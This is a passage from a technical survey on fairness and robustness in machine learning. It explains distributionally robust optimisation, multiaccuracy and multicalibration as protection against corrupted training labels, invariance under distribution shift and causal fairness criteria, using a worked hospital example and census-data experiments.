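Minimising the worst group's loss does not control criteria such as demographic parity, which compare two groups' decisions. A model can satisfy them at one hospital and fail them at another. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, therefore apply the worst case to the fairness violation itself:

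minimise over θ: E_train[loss] + λ × (maximum over the ambiguity set of the fairness violation)

The constant λ sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. The violation is a measure of statistical dependence between the prediction and the protected attribute. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, it equals c² up to a constant, where c is the size of the correlation between prediction and group. In the simplest of their ambiguity sets, a shift can raise this correlation by up to r, so the worst case is

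(c + r)² = c² + 2rc + r²

The hospital's split mark rule flags 23% of majority patients and no minority patients, which gives c = 0.17 and c² = 0.029. With r = 0.1, the worst case is 0.073. The middle term, 2rc, affects training most when c is small. Without it, the penalty is nearly flat near c = 0, so removing the last of the correlation barely reduces it.

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn define the set through a matrix that summarises predictions and groups. Their method needs no causal model or knowledge of the type of shift, but the same change in patients may correspond to a different r for each model. They prove that for any shift and any positive tolerance, some choice of λ and r keeps the demographic parity gap on the test distribution within that tolerance. However, the theorem does not limit the loss of accuracy. A large enough λ pushes the learner towards a model that gives everyone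 the same answer, which has no gap under any distribution.

In practice, the added robustness had little effect on accuracy. The researchers trained models on Californian census records to predict who has a high income, then tested them in all 50 US states, with four groups defined by race and gender. They tuned every method to an equal opportunity violation of 0.02 on the training data. An earlier method, which used the same fairness measure without an ambiguity set, had an average violation of 0.051 across the states and an accuracy of 70.2%. The best version of Dr. FERMI reduced the violation to 0.035 at an accuracy of 69.7%. Using CVaR for the loss as well gave a violation of 0.043 and an accuracy of 70.3%. The average violation across the states was therefore higher than in the training data for all three methods, but it rose less for the two robust ones.

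### One ball for corruption and shift

If P_train is within distance δ₁ of P0, and P_test is within distance δ₂ of P0, then P_test is within δ₁ + δ₂ of P_train. A ball of that radius around P_train therefore accounts for both deviations from P0. Awasthi and colleagues formalise this in a definition and a theorem.

They define the robust loss of a model h as its worst loss when the test distribution may differ from the clean one by up to δ:

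robust loss(h, δ) = maximum over Q with d(Q, P0) ≤ δ of E_Q[loss(h)]

An algorithm is train-and-test robust with factor C if, for every P_train within δ₁ of P0, it returns an acceptable model with probability at least 2/3 when given enough samples from P_train. A model is acceptable if its robust loss at radius δ₂ is at most C times the lowest achievable, plus an arbitrarily small error. This standard is demanding because the returned model is compared with the best model chosen with full knowledge of the clean distribution.

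Write η(δ) for the lowest robust loss that any model in the class achieves at radius δ. The theorem concerns a learner that applies DRO to a ball of radius δ₁ + δ₂ around P_train, and it holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality:

robust loss(ĥ, δ₂) ≤ η(2δ₁ + δ₂)

The proof takes two steps.

1. Every allowed test distribution is within δ₂ of P0, so it lies inside the training ball. The worst loss over that ball is therefore an upper bound on the robust loss of the returned model ĥ.
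2. Everything in the training ball is within δ₁ + (δ₁ + δ₂) = 2δ₁ + δ₂ of P0. The learner's minimum over the smaller ball cannot exceed the best possible minimum over the larger one, which is η(2δ₁ + δ₂).

The corruption counts twice because the learner doesn't know in which direction the data moved. For the Lipschitz linear model, the norm formula gives the price of corruption directly. If w* is the best model at radius δ₂, then

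η(2δ₁ + δ₂) ≤ η(δ₂) + 2δ₁ζ‖w*‖

With ζ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 5 and δ₁ = 0.02, corruption adds at most 0.2 to the worst-case loss. The training procedure uses only the sum δ₁ + δ₂, as the coefficient of the penalty. The best argument for a single ball is therefore that a developer would train the same model whether the problem was corruption or shift, which may be impossible to tell apart from the training data alone.

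The theorem assumes unlimited data and computing time. Awasthi and colleagues designed their efficient algorithms mostly for bell-shaped inputs and for a distance that limits how far any single example can move. For estimating a mean, the robust objective yields a compromise between the mean and the median. For classification, they also allow a small fraction of the training records to be arbitrary. In that setting, they supplement the robust objective with a step that gives outliers less weight.

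The argument is weakest for total variation distance. Under the 0–1 loss, an adversary with radius δ can turn a fraction δ of correct predictions into errors, so every rule's worst-case risk is R(h) + δ, capped at 1, and the order of the rules doesn't change. Awasthi and colleagues prove that plain ERM is already train-and-test robust in this case, with a factor of 2 + 2δ₁/δ₂. In the invented hospital example, the ball needs a radius of 0.45 to include the second hospital's distribution, even without the contributor's attack. At that radius, the worst-case risks are 50% for the mark rule, 51.6% for the majority tissue rule and 52% for the even tissue rule. DRO therefore selects the mark rule, even though that rule fails at the second hospital.

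Covering fairness with the same ball requires an even larger radius. If records include the patient's group, a minority with a 10% share is at total variation distance 0.9 from the whole population. The contributor's attack adds 0.01 and the move to the second hospital adds 0.45. The total, 1.36, exceeds the largest possible distance, 1, so the ball contains every distribution.

*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) uses a single objective with a separate parameter for each of three sources of error: small perturbations of many examples, arbitrary changes to a few, and the error from a finite sample. For the first two, it replaces each example's loss with the worst loss among nearby points, then takes a CVaR over the results.

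Li and colleagues, in their work on contaminated data, object to including contamination in the ambiguity set. They agree that a set combining a Wasserstein ball with a fraction ε of arbitrary records contains the test distribution, but the resulting error bounds grow with the number of features. When the Wasserstein radius shrinks to zero, the objective also becomes a form of CVaR, which gives the most weight to the high-loss records that an attacker may have planted. They instead estimate what the clean data would have shown and apply the ambiguity set only to the later shift. For linear models with convex Lipschitz losses and inputs of bounded variance, the corruption then adds an error proportional to √ε, regardless of the number of features.

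### Choosing the groups and the radius

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though not for the people the model is later used on. CVaR needs only the minimum share α, which a developer can sometimes estimate without learning anyone's group. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, suggest a survey with coin flips. Each participant flips a coin in private and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and answer according to the second flip. If a fraction β report belonging to the group, its true share is about 2β − 1/2, so a result of 30% would indicate a 10% minority. Any participant could plausibly attribute their answer to the coin.

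The radius of a ball is harder to set. When the ball has to cover only sampling error, the developer can shrink it as the sample grows, and Kuhn and colleagues note that DRO then converges to the ordinary problem under the true distribution. But more records from the first hospital do not reduce its distance from the second, which is 0.45. The developer can learn that distance only from data collected at the second hospital or from knowledge of how its staff use the portable machine. A radius below 0.45 leaves the second hospital outside the set, so the guarantee does not apply to it. A very large radius penalises the linear model's weights so heavily that they shrink to zero, and every patient receives the same prediction.

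## Accuracy for every group as a defence against corruption

A guarantee from DRO depends on an ambiguity set chosen before training. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, start instead from a fairness property of the trained model. They prove that if a model's predictions are right on average in every group, then corruption in one group's records can barely change the average prediction for any other group.

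### Right on average in every group

The property concerns models that return a score p(x) between 0 and 1, meant as the probability of a positive outcome. Let 𝒞 be a collection of groups, which may overlap. A model is multiaccurate with tolerance τ if every group C in 𝒞 satisfies

|E[(Y − p(X)) · 1(X in C)]| ≤ τ

The factor 1(X in C) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The average runs over the whole population, so dividing it by the group's share gives the error within the group. At τ = 0.01, the average score of a group with a 10% share must be within 10 percentage points of the group's true rate, but a group with a 1% share gets no protection. Blanc (2026) points out in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that the guarantee has to be somewhat weaker for small groups if the learner is to use a reasonable sample size, because few examples come from those groups.

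Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because it requires each score to match the rate of positive outcomes among the members of each group who receive it. Suppose half of a group scores 0.9, the other half scores 0.1, and 50% of each half have a positive outcome. The group's average score matches its overall rate of positive outcomes, so the model is multiaccurate for that group, but each score is off by 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues' "calibration within groups" imposes the same requirement on two groups, and multicalibration extends it to a large collection of overlapping groups.

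Both properties constrain a model only on the groups in the collection. At the first hospital, a model that gives every patient a score of 0.2 is multicalibrated for the two patient groups, because 20% of each group is sick. It is no longer multicalibrated once the collection includes patients with a mark, because 83% of them are sick.

### A few labels can change every prediction

ERM offers no such protection, and Hu and colleagues show why with two candidate rules, one that predicts 1 for everyone and one that predicts 0 for everyone. Half the population has label 1 and half has label 0. In a sample of 10,000 records with 5,010 ones, ERM predicts 1 for everyone. If an attacker changes eleven of the ones to zeros, 4,999 remain and ERM predicts 0 for everyone. For a group whose members all have label 1, every prediction changes from correct to wrong, even though the attacker changed none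 of that group's records. The overall error rate stays near 50%.

Multigroup robustness excludes this. Let S be the clean dataset of n records and S′ the version that the learner receives, and let p and p′ be the models it would train on each. The algorithm is multigroup robust if, with high probability over the draw of the clean inputs, every group C satisfies

|E[(p(X) − p′(X)) · 1(X in C)]| ≤ L + D + slack

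L is the change in the number of positive labels in C, divided by n. D is the number of C's records that the attacker added or removed, also divided by n. The slack is a small tolerance. The bound must hold for every S′, of any size, that an attacker could produce.

The next table applies the bound to the hospital's 10,000 records, leaving out the slack. Every change affects only the minority's 1,000 records, so the majority's average score cannot move. The last column divides L + D by the minority's 10% share.

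| Change to the minority's records | L | D | Largest move in the minority's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel 100 sick patients as healthy | 0.01 | 0 | 10 points |
| Add 100 fake healthy patients | 0 | 0.01 | 10 points |
| Add 100 fake sick patients | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20 points |
| Relabel 100 sick patients as healthy and 100 healthy patients as sick | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

The first row shows the contributor's attack. Under ERM, it replaced the mark rule with the split mark rule and lowered the minority's rate of positive predictions from 23% to 0, a drop more than twice as large as the bound allows. In the last row, half of the minority's "sick" labels belong to healthy patients, but the total number of "sick" labels is unchanged. The bound then keeps the average score where it was but doesn't restrict which patients receive the high scores.

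### Why two multiaccurate models must agree

The proof compares the totals of the scores that two models give each group. Before the contributor's attack, 200 minority patients have the label "sick", so a model that is multiaccurate on those records gives minority patients scores that add up to about 200. For a model that is multiaccurate on the records after the attack, the total is about 100. The two totals can differ only by about as much as the labels do. For the majority, each model's scores add up to about 1,800.

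If the attacker adds or removes records, the two models are accurate on different lists of people. But each score lies between 0 and 1, so each added or removed record changes a total by at most 1, which accounts for the term D.

Any standard multiaccuracy algorithm is robust in this sense if the attacker can change only the distribution and the learner still receives independent draws from it. An attacker who edits the sample after seeing it is harder to handle, because the standard algorithms assume they can draw fresh, independent data for each correction. Hu and colleagues therefore require accuracy on the received records, which an algorithm can check wherever they came from. Comparing the totals then gives the bound for the people in the clean sample.

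To extend it to the whole population, they assume uniform convergence, which means that for every model the algorithm could return, each group's average score in the clean sample is close to its average in the population. The attacker's edits can influence which of these models the algorithm returns, but cannot make it return any other. The argument therefore covers an attacker who inspects the whole sample, whom the kernel framework could not easily describe.

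Hu and colleagues also prove a converse, that every multigroup robust algorithm is multiaccurate under certain conditions. On clean data from any distribution, the algorithm's average score over the whole population must be close to the true average outcome. This condition excludes learners that are trivially robust because they ignore their data. The proof also requires uniform convergence and a family of models that includes one scoring everyone 1.

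The hospital's minority shows how the proof works. Suppose every patient in the hospital is labelled "healthy". The overall average score must then be near 0, and since scores cannot be negative, the minority's total is near 0 too. Restoring the true labels changes 200 minority labels, so by robustness the total can rise to about 200 at most. Now suppose every patient is labelled "sick", which puts the minority's total near 1,000. Restoring the true labels changes 800 minority labels, so the total cannot fall much below 200. The minority's total under the true labels must therefore be about 200, which is the true number of sick patients in the minority.

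### Correcting an existing model

Hu and colleagues give an algorithm that makes any trained model multiaccurate on its training records:

1. Train a model p on the data with any learning algorithm.
2. For each group, add up p(x) − y over its records and divide by n, the size of the whole dataset.
3. If no group's result exceeds τ in size, return p.
4. Otherwise pick a group whose result does. Lower the score of every member by τ if the result is positive, or raise it by τ if it is negative.
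5. Set any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1, then go back to step 2.

The loop must end because each correction reduces the model's average squared error on the records. Shifting a group's scores by τ lowers that error by at least 2τ², minus at most τ² for overshooting, so the net reduction is at least τ². The error starts at 1 or less, so the loop makes at most 1/τ² corrections. With enough data, the corrected model's squared error on the population exceeds the original's by at most 2τ.

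At the hospital, ERM returns the split mark rule after the attack. The rule gives every minority patient a score of 0, while 100 of their records are labelled "sick", so the minority's result in step 2 is −0.01. With τ = 0.005, ten corrections raise every minority patient's score to 0.05, and the algorithm stops. On the unaltered labels, it would have stopped at 0.15. In both cases, sick and healthy minority patients get the same score, and a cut-off of 0.5 would still leave all the sick ones undiagnosed.

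A finer collection of groups helps if the labels are correct. If minority patients with a mark formed their own group, correcting on the unaltered records would raise that group's average score above 0.6. But the contributor altered this group's records, so the correction would move the average toward 39%, the share still labelled "sick", when the true rate is 83%. Multigroup robustness limits how far a group's own corrupted records can move its average, but it does not undo the corruption.

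The sample sizes proven sufficient are also very large. With the hospital's four rules, two patient groups and 95% confidence, the uniform convergence formula gives about 7,200 records at τ = 0.1. The slack is then 4τ, or 0.4, which is four times the minority's share of the population. Reducing the slack to 0.01 takes about 18 billion records. These figures are pessimistic because the proof counts every possible sequence of corrections separately, even when many lead to the same model.

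### Tests on census records

In experiments, the method worked with far less data. Hu and colleagues used 2018 census records of 20,667 people in Louisiana to predict who earned more than $50,000, with groups defined by race and sex. They trained five kinds of model: logistic regression, a small neural network, nearest neighbours, a decision tree and XGBoost, which combines many trees.

The first attack relabelled a random share of the lower-earning white men as high earners and left the records of white women, Black men and Black women unchanged. As the share grew, logistic regression, the neural network and nearest neighbours made larger average errors on the unchanged groups. After correction on the same corrupted records, the models' errors stayed low and their accuracy was similar to before.

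The decision tree needed no correction, and XGBoost needed little. Race and sex were among the inputs, so a tree could split on them and in effect learn each group separately. Some ordinary models are therefore already robust in this sense, though learning each group separately becomes less practical with more overlapping groups.

The second attack used the records of white men to increase errors on white women. The researchers clustered a separate set of people by similarity and found the clusters that contained white women. They took the records of the lower-earning white men in those clusters, relabelled them as high earners and added copies to the training data. One or two copies of each record were enough to increase the three vulnerable models' errors on white women, while the corrected versions' errors stayed near zero.

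Relabelling Black men did much less damage to other groups than relabelling white men, because there were fewer Black men in the data. The damage also depended on the task. When the models predicted who had public health insurance, label changes noticeably harmed only logistic regression.

These results provide little evidence about the smallest groups. The researchers divided each group's error by the size of the whole test set. Asian residents made up only 2% of the sample, so their error could not exceed about 0.02, however bad the predictions were. For this reason, the researchers left this group out of the main comparisons.

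### From group averages to the lowest possible error

A guarantee about averages can become a guarantee about errors if the collection 𝒞 contains more than groups of people. Blanc includes the learner's candidate rules in 𝒞 and requires the model's scores to match the labels on average when both are weighted by each rule's predictions. This form of multiaccuracy is equivalent to the best possible protection against an attacker who changes only labels.

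Suppose two candidate rules disagree only on one kind of scan, which makes up 10% of the data. An attacker changes the labels on half of these scans, or 5% of the total, so both rules fit equally well. A learner that commits to one rule risks a 10% error. A multiaccurate model gives these scans a score of 0.5. If the hospital decides each one by a coin toss, its expected error is 5% whichever rule is correct. In general, when an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the data, random predictions reduce the worst error from 2ε to ε.

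Kearns and Li's limit for malicious noise also assumes a fixed rule. At a corruption rate of 4.8%, the limit is 5% error, and Blanc shows that random predictions can lower it to 2.5%. Transforming the scores of a calibrated and multiaccurate model can achieve this, although Blanc's direct algorithm needs less data. A hospital may not want to use random predictions for diagnosis, but when no single input is common, the learner can make each random choice in advance and return a fixed rule with a similar error.

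Blanc proves that no single algorithm can achieve the lowest error against both malicious noise and label-only corruption, even with unlimited data. However, one algorithm can do better than every fixed rule against both of these and against strong contamination, where its error is 1.5ε instead of 2ε.

### Populations that nobody has sampled

The same property protects some estimates from distribution shift. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) consider an analyst who has labelled data from a source population and wants the average outcome in a target population. The usual method, propensity score reweighting, estimates how much more common each kind of person is in the target and weights the source records accordingly. It requires a new model for each target.

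Kim and colleagues instead train one model on the source and average its scores over the people in the target. They call the model universally adaptable if, for every target, this estimate is nearly as accurate as reweighting with any weights from a chosen family. Multiaccuracy is enough, provided that the collection includes those weights in place of group memberships. If w(x) is the true ratio of target to source frequencies, then

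E_source[w(X)(Y − p(X))] = E_target[Y − p(X)]

Multiaccuracy keeps the left side within τ of zero, so the average score in the target is accurate to within τ. If the family contains only an approximation to w, the possible error grows as the approximation gets worse. Kim and colleagues call their property multicalibration, but they say in a footnote that they use the weaker version, multiaccuracy. *HappyMap* (2023) also notes that multiaccuracy is sufficient, and extends the approach from estimating averages to predicting individual outcomes and measuring their uncertainty. *Multi-CATE* (2024) uses the approach to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people.

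Selection bias is one such shift. When the hospital recorded only one in nine minority patients, the correct weights were 5/9 for the majority and 5 for the minority. If a model is multiaccurate for both groups with τ = 0.002, its estimate of the local disease rate is off by at most (5/9 + 5) × 0.002, or about 1.1 percentage points, even if the local proportions were unknown during training.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 15-year death rates in two American health surveys. The rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. The table gives the size of the error, in percentage points, for four ways of estimating the target rate. A random forest is a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

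| Population | Source average | Reweighting | Random forest | Corrected random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 8.20 | 1.73 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

Correction improved the forest's estimate for every subgroup except the oldest. Reweighting with a separate model for each subgroup did better than correction for Hispanic people, with an error of 0.48 points, and about as well for Black people. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites two studies in which multicalibrated models matched or beat reweighting under covariate shift.

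The family of weights has to suit the shift. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues exaggerated the differences between two surveys. A model corrected with decision trees stayed accurate when a decision tree had generated the shift, but made large errors when logistic regression had generated it.

### When the link between input and label changes

All of this assumes covariate shift, but at the second hospital the link between mark and disease changes too. At the first hospital, a score of 0.83 for patients with a mark and 0.013 for the rest is multicalibrated for the two patient groups and for patients with and without a mark. At the second hospital, where half of patients have a mark, the same score averages 42%, but the true disease rate is still 20%.

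Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, respond by letting the weights depend on the label as well as the input. They take data from several environments and, for each one, weight every example by how much more common it is there than in the pooled data. A model that is multicalibrated for these weights is calibrated in every environment. In the hospital example, 83% of patients with a mark are sick at one hospital and 20% at the other, and the share is 40% if the developer pools equal numbers of patients from both. No score based on the mark alone can be right for these patients at both hospitals, so the requirement excludes the spurious rule.

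Wu and colleagues prove that this form of multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, which requires the best way to turn a representation of the input into a prediction to be the same in every environment. The multicalibration condition can be impossible to satisfy, because if the label itself is one of the weights, only a perfect predictor meets it. If the weights depend only on inputs, the true probability of each label always meets it. The condition can also be too easy to satisfy, since a constant score of 0.2 meets it at both hospitals.

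Their algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, had a typical error of 0.428 in predicting incomes across occupations, compared with 0.487 for ERM and 0.455 for the best competing method. A model trained on data from the target reached 0.332. On satellite images used to estimate poverty, MC-Pseudolabel's advantage over ERM was well within the margin of error.

A developer may have only unlabelled data from the second hospital. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposes a measure for this case that allows any kind of shift. For each candidate rule f, take the rate at which the model h disagrees with f on the test inputs and subtract f's error on the training data. The largest result is h's shift multiaccuracy error. The test error then satisfies

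test error of h ≤ shift multiaccuracy error of h + λ

where λ is the lowest total of training error and test error that any single candidate rule achieves. The proof takes that rule as f. The model can err only where it disagrees with f or where f itself errs, and the measure bounds the disagreement by f's training error plus the shift multiaccuracy error. An older bound, for a model chosen by training error, also added the lowest training error of any rule, and Stavropoulos shows that a learner can avoid this term by training for multiaccuracy.

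λ is 13.2% because the majority tissue rule errs on 6.6% of patients at each hospital. But the mark rule and the majority tissue rule both fit the first hospital's unaltered records, and they disagree on half of the second hospital's patients. Any model must often disagree with at least one of them, so its shift multiaccuracy error is at least 19%. The developer can see from the unlabelled scans that the choice of rule matters, but cannot know λ or tell which rule to trust without labels from the second hospital.

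### Groups and labels that are missing from the records

Like group DRO, the correction requires a list of groups and a record of who belongs to each. The Louisiana data included race and sex. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies models whose developers have only proxies for such attributes. It derives upper limits on how far such a model can be from multiaccuracy or multicalibration in the true groups, and shows that correcting the model for the proxy groups lowers those limits. There is still no guarantee for a group that nobody has thought of and that no proxy or combination of weights approximates.

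A group whose labels are wrong needs better labels, which may be expensive. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) measures and corrects multicalibration using weak labels, which carry only partial information about the true ones. In its experiments, correction with weak data could improve models trained on either clean or weak labels. The method requires knowing how the weak labels relate to the true ones, and the hospital's developers don't know this about the contributor's changes.

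## Predictions that do not depend on a protected or spurious attribute

Liu and colleagues matched fairness criteria to distribution shift problems by replacing the protected group with an environment. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel draw similar parallels in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020). In each case, some statistic must be the same across the values of an attribute A, which can be a protected group, an environment or a spurious feature such as the portable machine's mark.

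### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Write Y for the label and Ŷ for the prediction. "Not depending on A" can then mean three things:

- **Independence:** Ŷ is independent of A. For yes-or-no predictions this is demographic parity.
- **Separation:** Ŷ is independent of A among people with the same label. This is equalised odds, and equal opportunity is the half of it that concerns positive labels.
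- **Sufficiency:** Y is independent of A among people with the same prediction. Any score that is calibrated within every group satisfies it.

Let A be the mark, and suppose that the even tissue rule catches 90% of sick patients and raises false alarms for 6.25% of healthy ones, with or without a mark. That gives its overall error of 7%. The figures at the first hospital are:

| | Mark rule, marked | Mark rule, unmarked | Even tissue rule, marked | Even tissue rule, unmarked |
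|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all patients | 100% | 0% | 75% | 7% |
| Flagged, among sick patients | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Flagged, among healthy patients | 100% | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Sick, among flagged patients | 83% | (none flagged) | 99% | 16% |

The even tissue rule satisfies separation but badly fails sufficiency, because a positive result is almost always right for a marked patient and usually wrong for an unmarked one. The mark rule satisfies sufficiency only because it never gives a marked and an unmarked patient the same prediction, which leaves no patients to compare.

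Now let A be the hospital. The even tissue rule flags the same share of sick patients at both hospitals, and the same share of healthy patients. At both, 78% of the patients it flags are sick. It therefore satisfies both separation and sufficiency, while the mark rule fails both. By Bayes' theorem, separation implies sufficiency when the base rate, the share of patients who are sick, is the same at every value of A, as it is at the two hospitals. Among marked and unmarked patients at the first hospital, the base rates are 83% and 1%, so no imperfect rule can satisfy both conditions, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

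So it matters what A stands for. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) warn against treating an attribute as an environment label, even where both lead to the same equation. A model that judges product reviews may have to ignore the star rating without having to ignore which website the review came from.

### Predictions that mean the same everywhere

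Invariant prediction aims for sufficiency across environments, the property that Wu and colleagues tied to multicalibration. Given the features computed from an input, the chance of a positive label must be the same in every environment. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of patients who all receive a score of 0.9. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the score probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

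Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them. Conversely, a developer can rescale the scores of any invariant classifier so that they are calibrated in all of these environments, without raising its squared error in any of them. To extend the analysis to environments outside the training data, such as a new hospital, Wald and colleagues study linear classifiers with normally distributed features. If there are more than twice as many training environments as spurious features, calibration in all of them forces the weight on every spurious feature to zero, except in degenerate cases. If each hospital is one environment, ten spurious features would require at least 21 hospitals. A classifier that gives every case the same score can still meet the calibration requirement, so the developer has to require accuracy as well.

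Training data often lacks environment labels. Creager and colleagues infer the environments by training an ordinary model, then dividing the training examples into two parts so that the relationship between the model's predictions and the true labels differs as much as possible between them. They then train an invariant learner with the two parts as its environments. They tested this on handwritten digits grouped into two classes, where colour matched the label for about 85% of training images but only 10% of test images. ERM classified 13.8% of the test images correctly, an invariant learner given the original environments 65.5%, and the same learner given the inferred environments 68.4%.

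The method needs a first model that relies on the spurious feature. A quarter of the labels in those data were wrong, so colour predicted the label better than shape did. When the researchers cut the share of wrong labels below 10%, ERM learned the shapes, the inferred environments discouraged the use of shape instead of colour, and the method failed.

### What causes what

A disease changes how a lung looks on a scan, so a classifier that reads scans infers a cause from its effect. This is anti-causal prediction. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, study it with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as A. They assume that the link between sex and pneumonia may change after training, but that the overall share of pneumonia patients stays fixed, as does the appearance of the scans for each combination of sex and diagnosis. The risk at deployment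 is then a weighted average over the four combinations:

R_test = Σ P(y) Σ P_test(a | y) R(y, a), summing over y and a

Only the weights P_test(a | y) can change. Under separation, the risk R(y, a) is the same for every a for each y, so changing the weights does not change the overall risk. With the mark as A, the even tissue rule has a risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 7%, however many patients have a mark. The mark rule is always wrong in two of the four combinations of y and a and always right in the other two, so its risk goes from 5% to 50% as the weights change.

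Separation guarantees a stable risk but not a low one. For example, a predictor that calls everyone healthy satisfies separation and has an error of 20% everywhere. Makar and D'Amour therefore add a second result, for cases where the features that the disease itself produces can be recovered from the image. In these cases, the best stable predictor uses only those features, and it satisfies separation. Requiring fairness in this sense lowers accuracy on data like the training set (7% error against 5% at the first hospital), but it does not lower the best accuracy that a stable predictor can achieve.

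Independence conflicts with that performance. At the first hospital, a rule that flagged marked and unmarked patients equally often would have to treat the mark as evidence against disease. Something similar happened in their experiment on 21,232 real chest X-ray studies. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men, then varied that share from 10% to 95% in the test data. An ordinary network did best on data like the training set and deteriorated quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened. A network with a penalty for violating independence learned the opposite link, associating pneumonia with men.

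A penalty for violating separation only partly worked, because it compares men and women with the same diagnosis, and a batch of 64 images contains few of each. The most stable network came from first weighting the data so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated. These weights count each man with pneumonia 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia 0.38 times. This network also came closest to equalised odds, although it was not trained directly on that criterion.

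In other problems, the input causes the label. Readers, for example, decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it. Veitch and colleagues propose a requirement on individuals called counterfactual invariance, which says that the prediction must stay the same if A had been different and everything not caused by A had stayed as it was. Nobody observes such alternatives, but the requirement implies a condition that can be checked in ordinary data. In anti-causal problems, that condition is separation. If the input causes the label and a common cause links A to the label, the condition is independence. For example, people who buy books may both write warmer reviews and vote "helpful" more readily, which links sentiment (A) to helpfulness (the label).

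Choosing the wrong condition can do harm. On clothing reviews with an artificial attribute encoded in the words "the" and "a", a separation penalty cut the share of predictions that changed with the attribute to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for an independence penalty. In another anti-causal task, where predictions were not meant to depend on sentiment, the independence penalty made them more sensitive to it. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, since a model can satisfy it on average while its predictions for individuals still change with the attribute.

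*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) applies counterfactual invariance to protected groups, where it becomes counterfactual fairness. The paper matches three sources of bias to three fairness criteria: independence, separation and sufficiency.

| How the group and the recorded label became linked | Example | Criterion equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
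|---|---|---|
| The group affects the recorded label but not the true one | Police arrest one group more often for the same crime | Demographic parity (independence) |
| Group and label both affect who enters the data | Sick people and wealthier people have more lab tests | Equalised odds (separation) |
| Group and predictors both affect who enters the data | A bank has records only for the people who chose it | Calibration (sufficiency) |

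These equivalences assume that A affects the label only through such distortions, and that no two effects happen to cancel each other out. The second assumption rules out coincidences like the nearly equal rates of positive predictions under the hospital's majority tissue rule.

Anthis and Veitch also simulated each distortion in census data on income. With mislabelling, their counterfactually fair model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the distorted data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the undistorted data (82.0% against 80.3%). Their theorem that the fair model is the most accurate on undistorted data covers only the two kinds of selection. For selection by label, it also requires the share of positive labels to stay the same. They leave open what the counterfactual means for an attribute like race. A Black defendant's white counterpart might have grown up in the same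 neighbourhood or in a different one, and the choice can change the prediction.

The table suggests that no single condition works in every case. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no fixed independence condition is valid for every kind of link between attribute and label, so an algorithm built on one will fail on some dataset. When they varied both the colour and the rotation of digits, ERM scored 25.2%, a standard invariant learner 39.6%, and their own method, which picks a condition for each attribute, 54.1%. To use their method, a person generally has to specify how each attribute came to be linked to the label, because this can be inferred from the data only under special assumptions.

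### One number for every bias

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, claims something stronger, that a single number shows when two biases do equal damage. The number is a conditional mutual information:

B = I(Ŷ; A | Y)

B measures how much information A gives about the prediction once the label is known, and it is zero exactly when separation holds. With the mark as A, the even tissue rule has B = 0 at both hospitals. The mark rule has B = 0.29 bits at the first hospital and 1 bit at the second, where marks are more evenly spread. B is a sound measure of how far a model is from separation.

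The theorem compares two problems with the same inputs and labels but different attributes. It assumes a smooth loss and an overlap η, the probability mass that the two input distributions share within each label. Mehta concludes that if the two values of B differ by at most ε, the worst-group accuracies differ by at most a constant times √ε/η, so equal values of B would imply equal worst-group accuracies.

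A small example refutes this. Suppose the input is a single yes or no, and the classifier repeats it as the prediction. In one problem the input matches the label 90% of the time, and in the other 60%. In both, A is a coin toss unrelated to anything else. The predictions do not depend on A, so both values of B are zero, and the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The theorem then implies equal worst-group accuracy, but the accuracies are 90% and 60%. B measures whether a classifier treats groups alike, so it can be zero even when the classifier does equally badly on every group. A smoother loss would not help, because neither B nor accuracy depends on the loss.

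The proof fails where Mehta infers that similar values of B make the two distributions of losses similar. Mehta justifies this step with the data processing inequality, but that inequality concerns how processing a variable reduces the information it carries and does not connect two separate problems.

An earlier step misuses Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on error: a classifier whose predictions leave much doubt about the label must often be wrong. Mehta treats it as an upper bound, and claims that the worst group's error is at most B plus the uncertainty about the label that remains once A is known, both in bits. At the first hospital, the mark leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the disease. A rule that calls everyone healthy has B = 0, so its worst-group error should be at most 23%, but it misdiagnoses every sick patient.

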